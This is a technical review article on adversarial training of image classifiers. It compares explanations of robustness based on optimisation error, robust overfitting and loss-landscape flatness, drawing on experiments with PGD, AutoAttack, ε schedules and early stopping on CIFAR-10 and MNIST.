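# Does lower training error explain why some adversarial training methods produce more robust models?

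## Adversarial training and how its success is measured

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to inputs altered on purpose to make it fail. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from ordinary ones by an amount a person can hardly see but that the model misclassifies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network without adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of unseen digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack on the images.

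Adversarial training repairs part of this damage, and how much depends on the procedure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested many published models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack. An adversarially trained network from Mądry's group scored 44.04%, and a later one that Carmon and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images scored 59.53%. Such differences might arise because some procedures lower the loss on altered training images further than others do. This explanation needs careful testing because several of the quantities involved have similar names but behave differently.

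### The min-max objective

The perturbation bound ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Without a bound, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel value may change by at most ε. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most ε, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is $\ell_\infty$ with ε = 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel.

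Write $w$ for the model's weights, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $N$ training inputs with their labels, and $Q$ for the loss. Adversarial training then tries to solve

$$\min_{w} J(w), \qquad J(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} Q(w;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

$J(w)$ is the adversarial risk, the average loss when each input is replaced with its worst perturbation within the bound. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on one input. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Mądry's group wrote the objective with an expectation over the whole data distribution, whereas the formula above uses a finite sum. A training algorithm can only use the finite sum, and much of the disagreement over what makes models robust concerns the difference between the sum and the expectation.

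The objective is attractive because a low value comes with a guarantee. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. If the worst-case loss on an image is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the true class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no allowed attack can change the model's answer for that image. The guarantee does not extend to other images.

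### One step of training

Nobody can carry out the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, since the loss is a badly behaved function of the pixels with many separate peaks. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs. It starts from a random perturbation inside the bound and repeats, for the $\ell_\infty$ norm,

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x Q(w;\, x + \delta^{(t)},\, y)\right).$$

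The gradient here is taken with respect to the image, with the weights fixed. Each pixel moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping brings any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. If a pixel starts at 100 and the bound is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step of 2 from 107 is clipped to 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 in these units on CIFAR-10. Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) used ten, which is enough to carry a pixel across the whole permitted range, which is 16 wide. Their paper, *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, compares training one shared model with schemes such as consensus and diffusion, in which each worker keeps its own model and averages it with its neighbours' models.

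Once PGD has perturbed a whole batch of $B$ images, an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed batch updates the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\mu}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla_w Q(w;\, x_b + \hat\delta_b,\, y_b),$$

where μ is the learning rate and $\hat\delta_b$ the perturbation that PGD found. Then the next batch comes up and the attack begins afresh against the new weights. With ten attack steps this costs about eleven gradient computations per update where normal training needs one.

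The weight step ignores the fact that the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obviously valid. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the step if the loss is smooth and the inner maximiser is exact, because the gradient at that maximiser then gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Neither condition holds here, since common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues conceded both points and relied on experiment, in which the loss on perturbed training images still fell steadily.

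The quality of the approximation matters because the reported training loss is measured at the perturbations the attack found, so it can only understate the true adversarial risk. A low training loss against a weak attack is therefore little evidence of robustness. At the larger perturbation bounds, a network trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. The evidence for PGD itself is fairly reassuring. Mądry's group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

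### Loss, error and the choice of checkpoint

The weight updates lower a loss, while published comparisons mostly rank models on error, the share of mistakes. Models with the same error can have different losses. In a two-class problem, a model misclassifies an image whether it gives the true class a probability of 0.49 or 0.01, but the loss is 0.71 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) tracked the loss on attacked test images while training a network on CIFAR-10. The loss climbed to around 4, although a model that gave all ten classes equal probability would score only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Most of the excess came from images the network already misclassified, where the loss can keep rising without adding to the error count. Stutz et al. also found that label smoothing, which trains the model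 towards less confident targets, lowered the robust loss without a comparable fall in robust error.

Loss and error can each be measured on training or test inputs. Robust training loss and robust training error are the loss and the share of mistakes on perturbed training inputs. Robust test error is the share of mistakes on perturbed test inputs, and robust accuracy is 100% minus robust test error. Claims that one model is more robust than another are nearly always about robust test error.

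The point in training at which robustness is measured also matters. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the standard CIFAR-10 experiment and found that robust test error was 43.2% at its lowest and 51.4% at the end of training. This is a case of robust overfitting, in which test error rises while training error is still falling. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last one is therefore nearly worthless. These checkpoints are called the best model and the final model, and their definitions vary slightly. Rice and colleagues chose the best model by its error on the test set itself, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, and averaged the last five epochs for the final figure. Cao and colleagues set aside about a thousand CIFAR-10 training images for validation and chose the checkpoint with the highest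 robust accuracy on those images as the best model. From here on, "best model" has this second meaning.

The "best" model is chosen by its accuracy against PGD, so it may not be the best against other attacks. In one of Cao's large-batch runs, the final model scored slightly higher than the "best" one under a stronger test (34.06% versus 33.93%).

### What AutoAttack adds to a PGD test

That stronger test was AutoAttack. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since it may miss a perturbation that would make the model misclassify an image. Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures in particular to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Large output scores alone can cause this. Dividing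 all the scores by a constant doesn't change the model's decisions, but for one model they examined, it was enough to make PGD effective again.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores can't affect;
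- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Accuracy measured this way can be lower than accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. For one defence, accuracy was 20.44% under the strongest single attack and 18.50% under all four together.

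AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. A model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% under the improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under the full set of attacks. Several defences that had claimed record robustness turned out weaker than Mądry's, so the new test changed the ranking as well as the scores. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim it is the strongest attack possible.

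AutoAttack is poorly suited to measuring loss because it stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, without trying to maximize the loss. Stutz and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack to measure robust error and PGD to measure robust loss.

### Two identities

Let the robust generalisation gap be robust test error minus robust training error. Then, trivially,

$$\text{robust test error} = \text{robust training error} + \text{robust generalisation gap}.$$

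The arithmetic holds for any model, but only if both errors are measured with the same attack. If training error is measured with ten-step PGD and test error with AutoAttack, the gap between them also includes the difference in strength between the two attacks.

The second identity splits the training loss. Let $J^*$ be the lowest value of the adversarial risk that any weights of the same model class could reach on the same data. The optimisation error is what remains above it:

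$$J(w) = J^* + \underbrace{\left(J(w) - J^*\right)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

For deep networks, $J^*$ is unknown. Because cross-entropy is never negative, the training loss is an upper bound on the optimisation error, but the bound is loose when the loss is high. $J^*$ is known in some simple settings. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate even after every allowed perturbation. In that setting $J^*$ is zero, although no finite weights attain it, so the training loss equals the optimisation error.

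One can often do without $J^*$. Suppose that methods $a$ and $b$ end at weights $w_a$ and $w_b$. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

$$J_a(w_a) - J_b(w_b) = \left(J_a^* - J_b^*\right) + \left(\text{optimisation error of } a - \text{optimisation error of } b\right).$$

If both methods have the same objective, model class and training data, then $J_a^* = J_b^*$ and the first bracket vanishes, so the difference in training loss equals the difference in optimisation error, even though neither error is known. If any of the three differs, the bracket remains. A larger ε gives the attacker more choices at every setting of the weights, so it can raise $J^*$ but not lower it. Adding a penalty term to the objective can also change $J^*$. A bigger network can have a lower $J^*$. When Mądry's group widened their networks, the final adversarial training loss fell, but this does not show that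 the optimisation error fell.

The two identities also use different measures, error in one and loss in the other. An argument that better optimisation leads to better robustness therefore has to show that lower loss means lower error, and that gains on training inputs carry over to test inputs. The three invented models in this table show how the second step can fail.

| Model (invented) | Robust training error | Robust generalisation gap | Robust test error |
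|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 points | 62% |
| B | 40% | 16 points | 56% |
| C | 15% | 43 points | 58% |

B is the most robust of the three, although C has the lowest training error and A has the smallest gap. Comparing only A and B would suggest that fitting the training data better makes a model more robust. Comparing only A and C would suggest the same, despite C's enormous gap, but comparing only B and C would suggest the opposite. Training error alone therefore can't rank the three by robustness. The gap can't either, because it would put A first, and A is the least robust.

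### Sharpness

Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly from their values at the end of training. In a flat region, the loss rises slowly. Researchers measure sharpness in two main ways.

Feng and Paudice use the curvature. They take the adversarial examples $\hat{x}_i$ that the attack found at the current weights, hold them fixed, and compute the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights:

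$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_w^2\, Q(w;\, \hat{x}_i,\, y_i)\right).$$

Near a minimum, a small change of length $r$ in the weights raises this loss by at most about $\tfrac12 \lambda_{\max} r^2$. Holding the examples fixed avoids differentiating through the whole attack, as the exact calculation would require, but it introduces a systematic bias. When the weights change, a real attacker would choose new perturbations, and the worst perturbations at the new weights produce at least as high a loss as the old ones do. If the original attack was exact, the adversarial risk therefore rises at least as fast as the fixed-example loss, and the eigenvalue can make a region look flatter than it is.

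Cao and colleagues avoid the Hessian and look at the loss directly. They draw a random direction $v$ in weight space and plot $J(w + \alpha v)$ as α moves away from zero, averaging the curves over several directions; a narrow valley is a sharp one. First they rescale the direction filter by filter, a filter being one of the small blocks of weights that a convolutional network slides across the image:

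$$v_{\ell,i} \leftarrow \frac{v_{\ell,i}}{\|v_{\ell,i}\|}\,\|w_{\ell,i}\|,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $i$ the filter. Every filter then changes in proportion to its own size. Without such a correction, rescaling the weights in ways that leave all predictions intact can change the measured sharpness. Stutz and colleagues do much the same layer by layer. They subtract the loss at the unperturbed weights, so that a model with a high loss does not count as sharp for that reason alone, and they run the attack anew at every perturbed setting. They average over test images, however, so their figure is not strictly about the training loss.

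The two measures can disagree because a valley can be steep in one direction and almost flat in the others. The eigenvalue measures curvature in the single sharpest direction among millions, while a random direction gives roughly the average curvature over all of them.

There are three competing explanations of why some adversarial training methods produce more robust models. The optimisation explanation is that the better methods get closer to the minimum of the adversarial training objective, and that their advantage on the training inputs carries over to new ones. The overfitting explanation is that methods can already fit the perturbed training inputs well enough, and the better ones keep the robust generalisation gap from growing. The flatness explanation is that the better methods end in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where a low training loss stays low when the landscape shifts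 slightly between training and test inputs.

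## The view that better optimisation produces more robust models

A low adversarial training loss limits how many training images an attacker can turn into mistakes. Any image misclassified under attack has a worst-case loss of at least $\ln 2$, and no image has a negative one, so averaging over the training set gives

$$\text{robust training error} \;\le\; \frac{J(w)}{\ln 2}.$$

An adversarial risk of 0.07 limits robust training error to about 10%, and a risk of 0.007 limits it to about 1%. Above a risk of 0.69, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The bound also requires the true worst-case loss, which PGD can underestimate.

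A high training error, on the other hand, limits how low the test error can go. Models seldom do better on new inputs than on their training inputs, so the robust generalisation gap is rarely negative. If a model gets 60% of its perturbed training images wrong, closing the gap completely would still leave it with a robust test error of about 60%. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer to every image has a robust error of 90% in both training and testing on ten equally common classes. Its gap is zero because it has learned nothing specific to the training images.

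The optimisation view is that many adversarially trained models still have a loss close to this floor. If so, a method that brings the loss nearer to $J^*$ should produce a more robust model.

### Capacity in the early experiments

Mądry and colleagues distinguished between solving the min-max problem and getting a low value at the solution. They argued that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, this value depends on the architecture. In their geometric picture, a robust classifier has to separate boxes around the data points rather than just the points themselves, which can take a far more complicated boundary.

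To test this on MNIST, they started with a tiny network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and kept doubling all three numbers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, where the limit was 8/255 on the same scale, they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider.

Small networks trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every image, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from unaltered images. As capacity grew, the final loss on the perturbed training images fell. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The main MNIST network, four doublings above the smallest, reached 89.3% accuracy under 100-step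 PGD with 20 restarts.

Mądry and colleagues took the steady fall in training loss as a sign that the classifier was becoming more robust. The evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. The loss curves cover only training images, and the wider networks' lower loss may come from a lower $J^*$. Extra width also helped without adversarial training, since larger networks trained on unaltered images resisted one-step attacks better.

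Mądry and colleagues attributed the collapse of the small networks to limited capacity, which they argued forced the networks to sacrifice accuracy on ordinary images to gain any robustness at all. Later experiments suggest that a better training procedure could have prevented the collapse in at least some of these networks, which would mean that limited capacity was not the full explanation.

### How a larger ε obstructs training

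Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the difficulty with a model that has a single weight $w$ and a single input $x = 1$. The ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{wx})$, so the weight should move far below zero. An attacker who can shift the input by ε changes the loss to

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,w + \epsilon |w|}\right).$$

The absolute value puts a kink at $w = 0$. Differentiating on either side of it gives these slopes:

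| ε | Slope just left of zero | Slope just right of zero | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If training starts near zero and has to move left, the first steps are much shorter at ε = 0.6 than without an attacker, because the slope in that direction is 0.2 instead of 0.5. At ε = 1.2 the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, so the loss rises in both directions from zero and the best weight is zero.

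Liu and colleagues prove a general version of the last case for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Once ε passes some threshold, setting all weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss and makes the classifier constant. Better optimisation can't help there, because $J^*$ itself is high.

The proof requires a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. But their initial weights are usually close to zero, and an untrained network behaves almost like a constant classifier. With random initial weights, the average CIFAR-10 training loss was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at ε = 8/255, both close to the 2.3026 that equal probabilities for all ten classes would give. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, at several values of ε. With a large ε, the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their initial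 values, and robust training error fell more slowly.

Some runs never leave this plateau. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is "dead", and adversarial training tends to favour dead units because no perturbation affects them. If every unit in a layer dies, training can't recover, because the layers after it receive a constant signal and the layers before it receive no gradient. This happens more often in narrow networks because they have fewer units per layer.

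Near the end of training the kink causes a different problem. For a smooth loss $Q$, Liu and colleagues show that

$$\|\nabla J(w_1) - \nabla J(w_2)\| \;\le\; L_{ww}\,\|w_1 - w_2\| + 2\epsilon L_{wx}.$$

The constants $L_{ww}$ and $L_{wx}$ limit how fast the weight gradient of the loss changes when the weights or the input change, respectively. As $w_1$ and $w_2$ approach each other, the first term on the right goes to zero but the second remains, because two almost identical models can have quite different worst perturbations of the same image. Each perturbation lies within ε of the image, so the two can be as much as 2ε apart, and the gradients computed from them can differ as a result. In the one-weight example, $L_{wx}$ is ½ near the kink, so the second term equals ε, the size of the jump in the table.

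In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks near a minimum, so the steps get smaller on their own. If the loss has a kink at the minimum, the gradient can stay large all the way there, so the weights bounce from one side to the other. The last 2,000 updates of the CIFAR-10 runs fit this description, with a gradient that was almost zero in ordinary training and grew with ε in adversarial training.

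Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem on this point, but it is weaker support than the measurements. It puts an upper limit on how often the gradient can exceed $\gamma\epsilon L_{wx}$, for a chosen multiple γ, so it cannot prove that gradients stay large. The printed limit, $4/(\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4)$, also seems to contain an error, since the last inequality in the proof rearranges to the weaker $4/(\gamma - 2)^2$.

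Liu and colleagues also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss, for trained CIFAR-10 models. These eigenvalues rose with ε, even after a correction for the overall scale of the loss. High curvature restricts the learning rate, because the standard guarantee that each step of gradient descent lowers a smooth loss requires the largest eigenvalue to stay below 2/η, where η is the learning rate (written μ earlier).

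Another experiment by Liu and colleagues links the curvature to the changing perturbations. They moved a trained model's weights a short distance both ways along a given direction and compared the adversarial examples at the two ends. When the direction was random, the perturbations stayed similar and robust error did not change, but along the direction of greatest curvature, the perturbations no longer resembled each other and robust error rose sharply.

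### Raising ε gradually

If a large ε obstructs the early steps, one remedy is to start with a small one. Liu and colleagues raised the bound during a warm-up of $D$ epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. In the linear version, the bound in epoch $d$ is

$$\epsilon(d) = \min\!\left(\epsilon_{\text{target}},\; \epsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\right),$$

and the cosine version replaces $d/D$ with $\tfrac12(1 - \cos(\pi d/D))$, which rises slowly at first. On CIFAR-10 the target was 8/255 and $\epsilon_{\max}$ was 16/255, so both versions reached the target halfway through the warm-up. From then on, training minimised the usual objective.

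The table shows the final models' robust test error under the strongest of the five attacks for each network. VGG is an older type of image network, and LeNet is a small network for recognising digits.

| Network and data | Strongest attack | Constant ε | Cosine schedule | Linear schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Square Attack | 19.58% | 16.78% | 17.05% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD with adaptive steps, score-ratio loss | 58.65% | 58.88% | 58.39% |
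| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD with adaptive steps, cross-entropy | 57.26% | 56.16% | 55.69% |

The schedules improved results by almost 3 points on MNIST and by 1 to 1.5 points on ResNet-18. For VGG, the differences are within the spread between repeated runs, and the cosine schedule did slightly worse than a constant ε, although Liu and colleagues describe the schedules as better in all cases. The linear schedule did, however, cut VGG's error on unaltered images from 28.25% to 23.56%.

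The paper's best robust accuracies come from a periodic version. It resets ε and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150, saves a model at the end of each period, and combines the three models' predictions. For ResNet-18, this lowered the error under the same attack to 50.29% with a constant ε and 49.71% with the cosine schedule. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from resetting the learning rate and combining three models rather than from the schedule for ε.

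Liu and colleagues published test errors for the scheduled runs but no training losses, so it is hard to say how far these results support the optimisation view. The modest gains on CIFAR-10 could have come from a lower training loss, as the argument about early plateaus would suggest, or from less time spent at full ε, which leaves less room for robust overfitting before the final checkpoint.

The small MNIST networks give much better evidence. Liu and colleagues used the same family of scaled layer sizes as Mądry's group and trained narrow networks from it at ε = 0.4. With 8 and 16 filters in the two convolutional layers, or 4 and 8, training at a constant ε failed to converge, but both schedules produced networks with competitive robust error. A network that does no better than a constant classifier has a far higher training loss than one that withstands attacks on most digits. The whole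 difference is optimisation error, because the architecture, data and final objective were the same in each comparison.

This weakens the argument that the earlier collapse was caused by limited capacity, though the two groups used different values of ε. Robust solutions existed for some very small networks, but the standard procedure failed to find them. Liu and colleagues cite similar evidence from pruning, in which researchers obtain small robust networks by removing parts of large ones.

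The benefit of scheduling ε did not come simply from a gentler start. In a separate MNIST comparison, Liu and colleagues kept ε constant and instead raised the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs. With a final learning rate of 0.0001, the result was worse than with an ε schedule. At 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge. The ε schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates.

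### A dataset for every time budget

The adversarial objective can be slow to minimise even for a linear model with an exact attack and no random sampling. Feng and Paudice prove this for a two-class problem. Take an example $x$ whose correct label is +1. The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which leaves the robust margin

$$M(w) = x^\top w - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

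where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst-case loss is $\ln(1+e^{-M})$. Every weight now has its own kink at zero, just like the single weight in the example from Liu and colleagues.

The theorem covers any ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps $T$ greater than 64/ε. For each pair, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can separate even under attack, but on which gradient descent from zero weights still has a loss of at least $\ln(1 + \epsilon/192)$ after $T$ steps. This holds for every constant step size η, so tuning η to the dataset and $T$ doesn't avoid this loss. For ordinary training, which has no attacker, earlier work that Feng and Paudice cite guarantees a loss of roughly $1/T$ with a fixed step size of at most 1, and roughly $1/T^2$ with a suitably large one.

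With ε = 1 and $T = 100$, the dataset is a single example whose first coordinate is 2. Its other $q^2$ = 1.6 billion coordinates all equal $1/q$, where $q = 4T^2 = 40{,}000$. The attacker can reduce the first coordinate only to 1, but can reverse the sign of all the others. The best classifier therefore puts all its weight on the first coordinate. However large $T$ is, the example has length $\sqrt5$ and the best classifier of unit length keeps a robust margin of 1, so the problem isn't hard in the usual sense.

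The first gradient step sets the main weight to η and each small weight to η/80,000. The 1.6 billion small weights add up to 20,000η, and the attacker exploits every one. The robust margin after this step is −19,998.5η.

The next step should bring the small weights back to zero, but it overshoots. The kink pulls on each small weight with about the same force however near zero the weight is. With a large enough step size, each one jumps from just above zero to about −η, then back to just above zero, and so on. For step sizes above about 0.007, the proof gives these limits at step 100:

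- the main coordinate adds at most $4\eta T = 400\eta$ to the margin;
- the small coordinates together take away at least $\epsilon q\eta/8 = 5{,}000\eta$.

The margin is therefore at most −4,600η. At η = 0.007, the loss is above 32, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ before training.

With smaller steps, the main weight instead grows too slowly. At ε = 1 it can add at most η to the margin per step, so with η below 0.007 it adds less than about 0.7 in 100 steps. Even if the small weights did no harm, the loss would still be at least about 0.4.

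The general constant in the theorem is far weaker than this example. At ε = 1 it is about 0.005, and a loss that low would guarantee that the data point is robustly classified. The theorem therefore rules out a uniform rate at which the loss goes to zero, but doesn't by itself imply misclassification. Feng and Paudice also prove that the loss on the same dataset rises infinitely often during training, whereas in ordinary logistic regression such increases eventually stop.

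The construction uses inputs with 1.6 billion numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and doubling $T$ multiplies the required dimension by about 16. The dataset also changes with the time budget. Feng and Paudice show that on any fixed dataset that is separable under attack, the loss falls at about $1/t$ after $t$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so continued training on the example built for $T = 100$ would eventually succeed. The theorem also assumes a linear model and a constant step size, whereas image-classification runs usually lower the learning rate, which would shrink the oscillation. The result makes it plausible that the kinks in the adversarial objective can slow training a great deal, but it gives no estimate of the optimisation error in a real network.

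### What the view predicts

Suppose two methods train the same network on the same data with the same objective, and one attack measures all the errors. Then

$$\text{test}_a - \text{test}_b = (\text{train}_a - \text{train}_b) + (\text{gap}_a - \text{gap}_b),$$

where "train" and "test" stand for the robust errors. The optimisation view predicts that among methods that underfit, meaning that their robust training error is still high, the first bracket will decide the sign. The method with the lower robust training error should have the higher robust accuracy.

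This claim is falsifiable. If method $a$ ends at 60% robust training error and method $b$ at 50%, $b$ should be more robust. The prediction fails if the gap between robust training and test error is more than ten points wider for $b$ than for $a$. A fair test changes only the optimiser and reports both errors at the same checkpoint. The schedule experiments on CIFAR-10 lack training error figures. Cao and colleagues' large-batch centralised runs, which end with high robust training error, are more promising for this test.

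The prediction that better optimisation produces more robust models doesn't apply to models that already fit their perturbed training data. Liu and colleagues cite work in which sufficiently large networks reached almost 0% adversarial training error. Any sizeable difference in robust accuracy between two such networks must come from a difference in their generalisation gaps.

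## The view that overfitting, not optimisation, limits robustness

In a standard adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, the second half of training lowers the training loss but makes the network less robust. On the overfitting view, this pattern explains most differences between methods, and a method that only lowered the training loss further would not improve robustness and could reduce it.

### Robust overfitting across datasets

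Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models to see how general the problem was. They used a 28-layer wide residual network for the main CIFAR-10 result and a smaller 18-layer network for most other experiments. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs and used a ten-step PGD attack. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 after epoch 100 and to 0.001 after epoch 150.

Training looked normal for the first 100 epochs. Robust test error reached its minimum just after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose while robust training error kept falling. This rise was not visible in ordinary accuracy, since the error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end.

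The same thing happened on other datasets. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Data | Perturbation bound | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
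| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet figure is the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs.

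The learning rate matters because large steps keep the weights bouncing around a minimum, while smaller steps let them settle. On CIFAR-10, the smaller steps first lowered the test error and then raised it. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, overfitting began before the rate had dropped at all. Rice and colleagues also tried gentler schedules on CIFAR-10, including a linear decline, a cosine curve and a series of small cuts spread over 500 epochs. The error curves were smoother but still showed overfitting, and none reached as low an error as a sudden drop in the rate did. Lowering the rate to 0.006 after epoch 100, instead of 0.01, reduced the 18-layer network's lowest error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but the network still overfitted afterwards.

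Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a 2019 method, minimises the loss on unaltered images plus a penalty on the largest change in the network's predictions that an allowed perturbation can cause. Its inventors reported a robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally took for a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. TRADES looked better largely because its inventors stopped training early. Their public code stopped after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Plain PGD training had an error of 42.3% at its own best checkpoint, with the same architecture and attack.

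### What early stopping shows

Early stopping means keeping the best checkpoint from training instead of the final one. To choose it without looking at the test set, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The checkpoint they chose for an 18-layer model had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points above the lowest of any checkpoint.

Early stopping tests the optimisation view more cleanly than most comparisons between methods. Two checkpoints from one run have the same $J^*$, so the one with the lower training loss has the lower optimisation error. At every network width Rice and colleagues tried, the most robust checkpoint had a higher robust training error than the final model. In the main CIFAR-10 run, robust test error rose by 8.2 points after the best checkpoint while robust training error fell, so the robust generalisation gap must have widened by more than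 that.

A lower optimisation error therefore doesn't always make a model more robust. But the narrower claim about underfitted models still holds, because training error and test error fall together just after the learning rate drops. Comparing different points in a single run also can't show whether another method could fit the training images equally well with a smaller gap between training and test error.

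Other ways of limiting the fit worked less well than early stopping, which gave the 18-layer network a robust test error of 46.7%. Without early stopping, the network ended at 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, and at 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. It ended at 53.0% with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and at 55.2% with a penalty on the squared weights, although one of the paper's tables gives 51.4% for the squared-weight penalty. Adding mixup or the squared-weight penalty to early stopping lowered the error by less than half a point. Adding cutout made no difference, and adding the absolute-weight penalty raised the error to 48.6%. If overfitting were the only obstacle to robustness, some of these standard remedies should have helped more.

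### Why a closer fit might do harm

Adversarially trained networks can memorise labels that are unrelated to the images. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on perturbed training images. Since random labels carry no information about the classes, such a network's accuracy on new images can be no better than chance, about 10%.

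Plain PGD training failed to converge on the random labels, and changing the architecture, the optimiser or the number of attack steps did not help. Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients, much as Liu and colleagues had done for large perturbation bounds. Training converged when they started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. This solved a real optimisation problem, but the model then fit the meaningless labels almost perfectly.

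For real labels, Dong and colleagues attribute overfitting to the training targets. One-hot labels train the network to give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, even under the worst perturbation. That confidence is unjustified for perturbed versions of images that naturally lie close to the boundary between two classes. On this account, the network fits the easier images first and later memorises the hard ones along with their inappropriate targets, which makes its predictions on new images worse.

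Two findings fit this account. Robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation bounds, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. And largely the same images were hard for two networks trained from different random starting weights. Kendall's rank coefficient between their per-image losses was 0.85, which means that, ignoring ties, both networks' losses put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. So some images are hard because of the data rather than an accident of one run, but that doesn't show that memorising them causes the overfitting.

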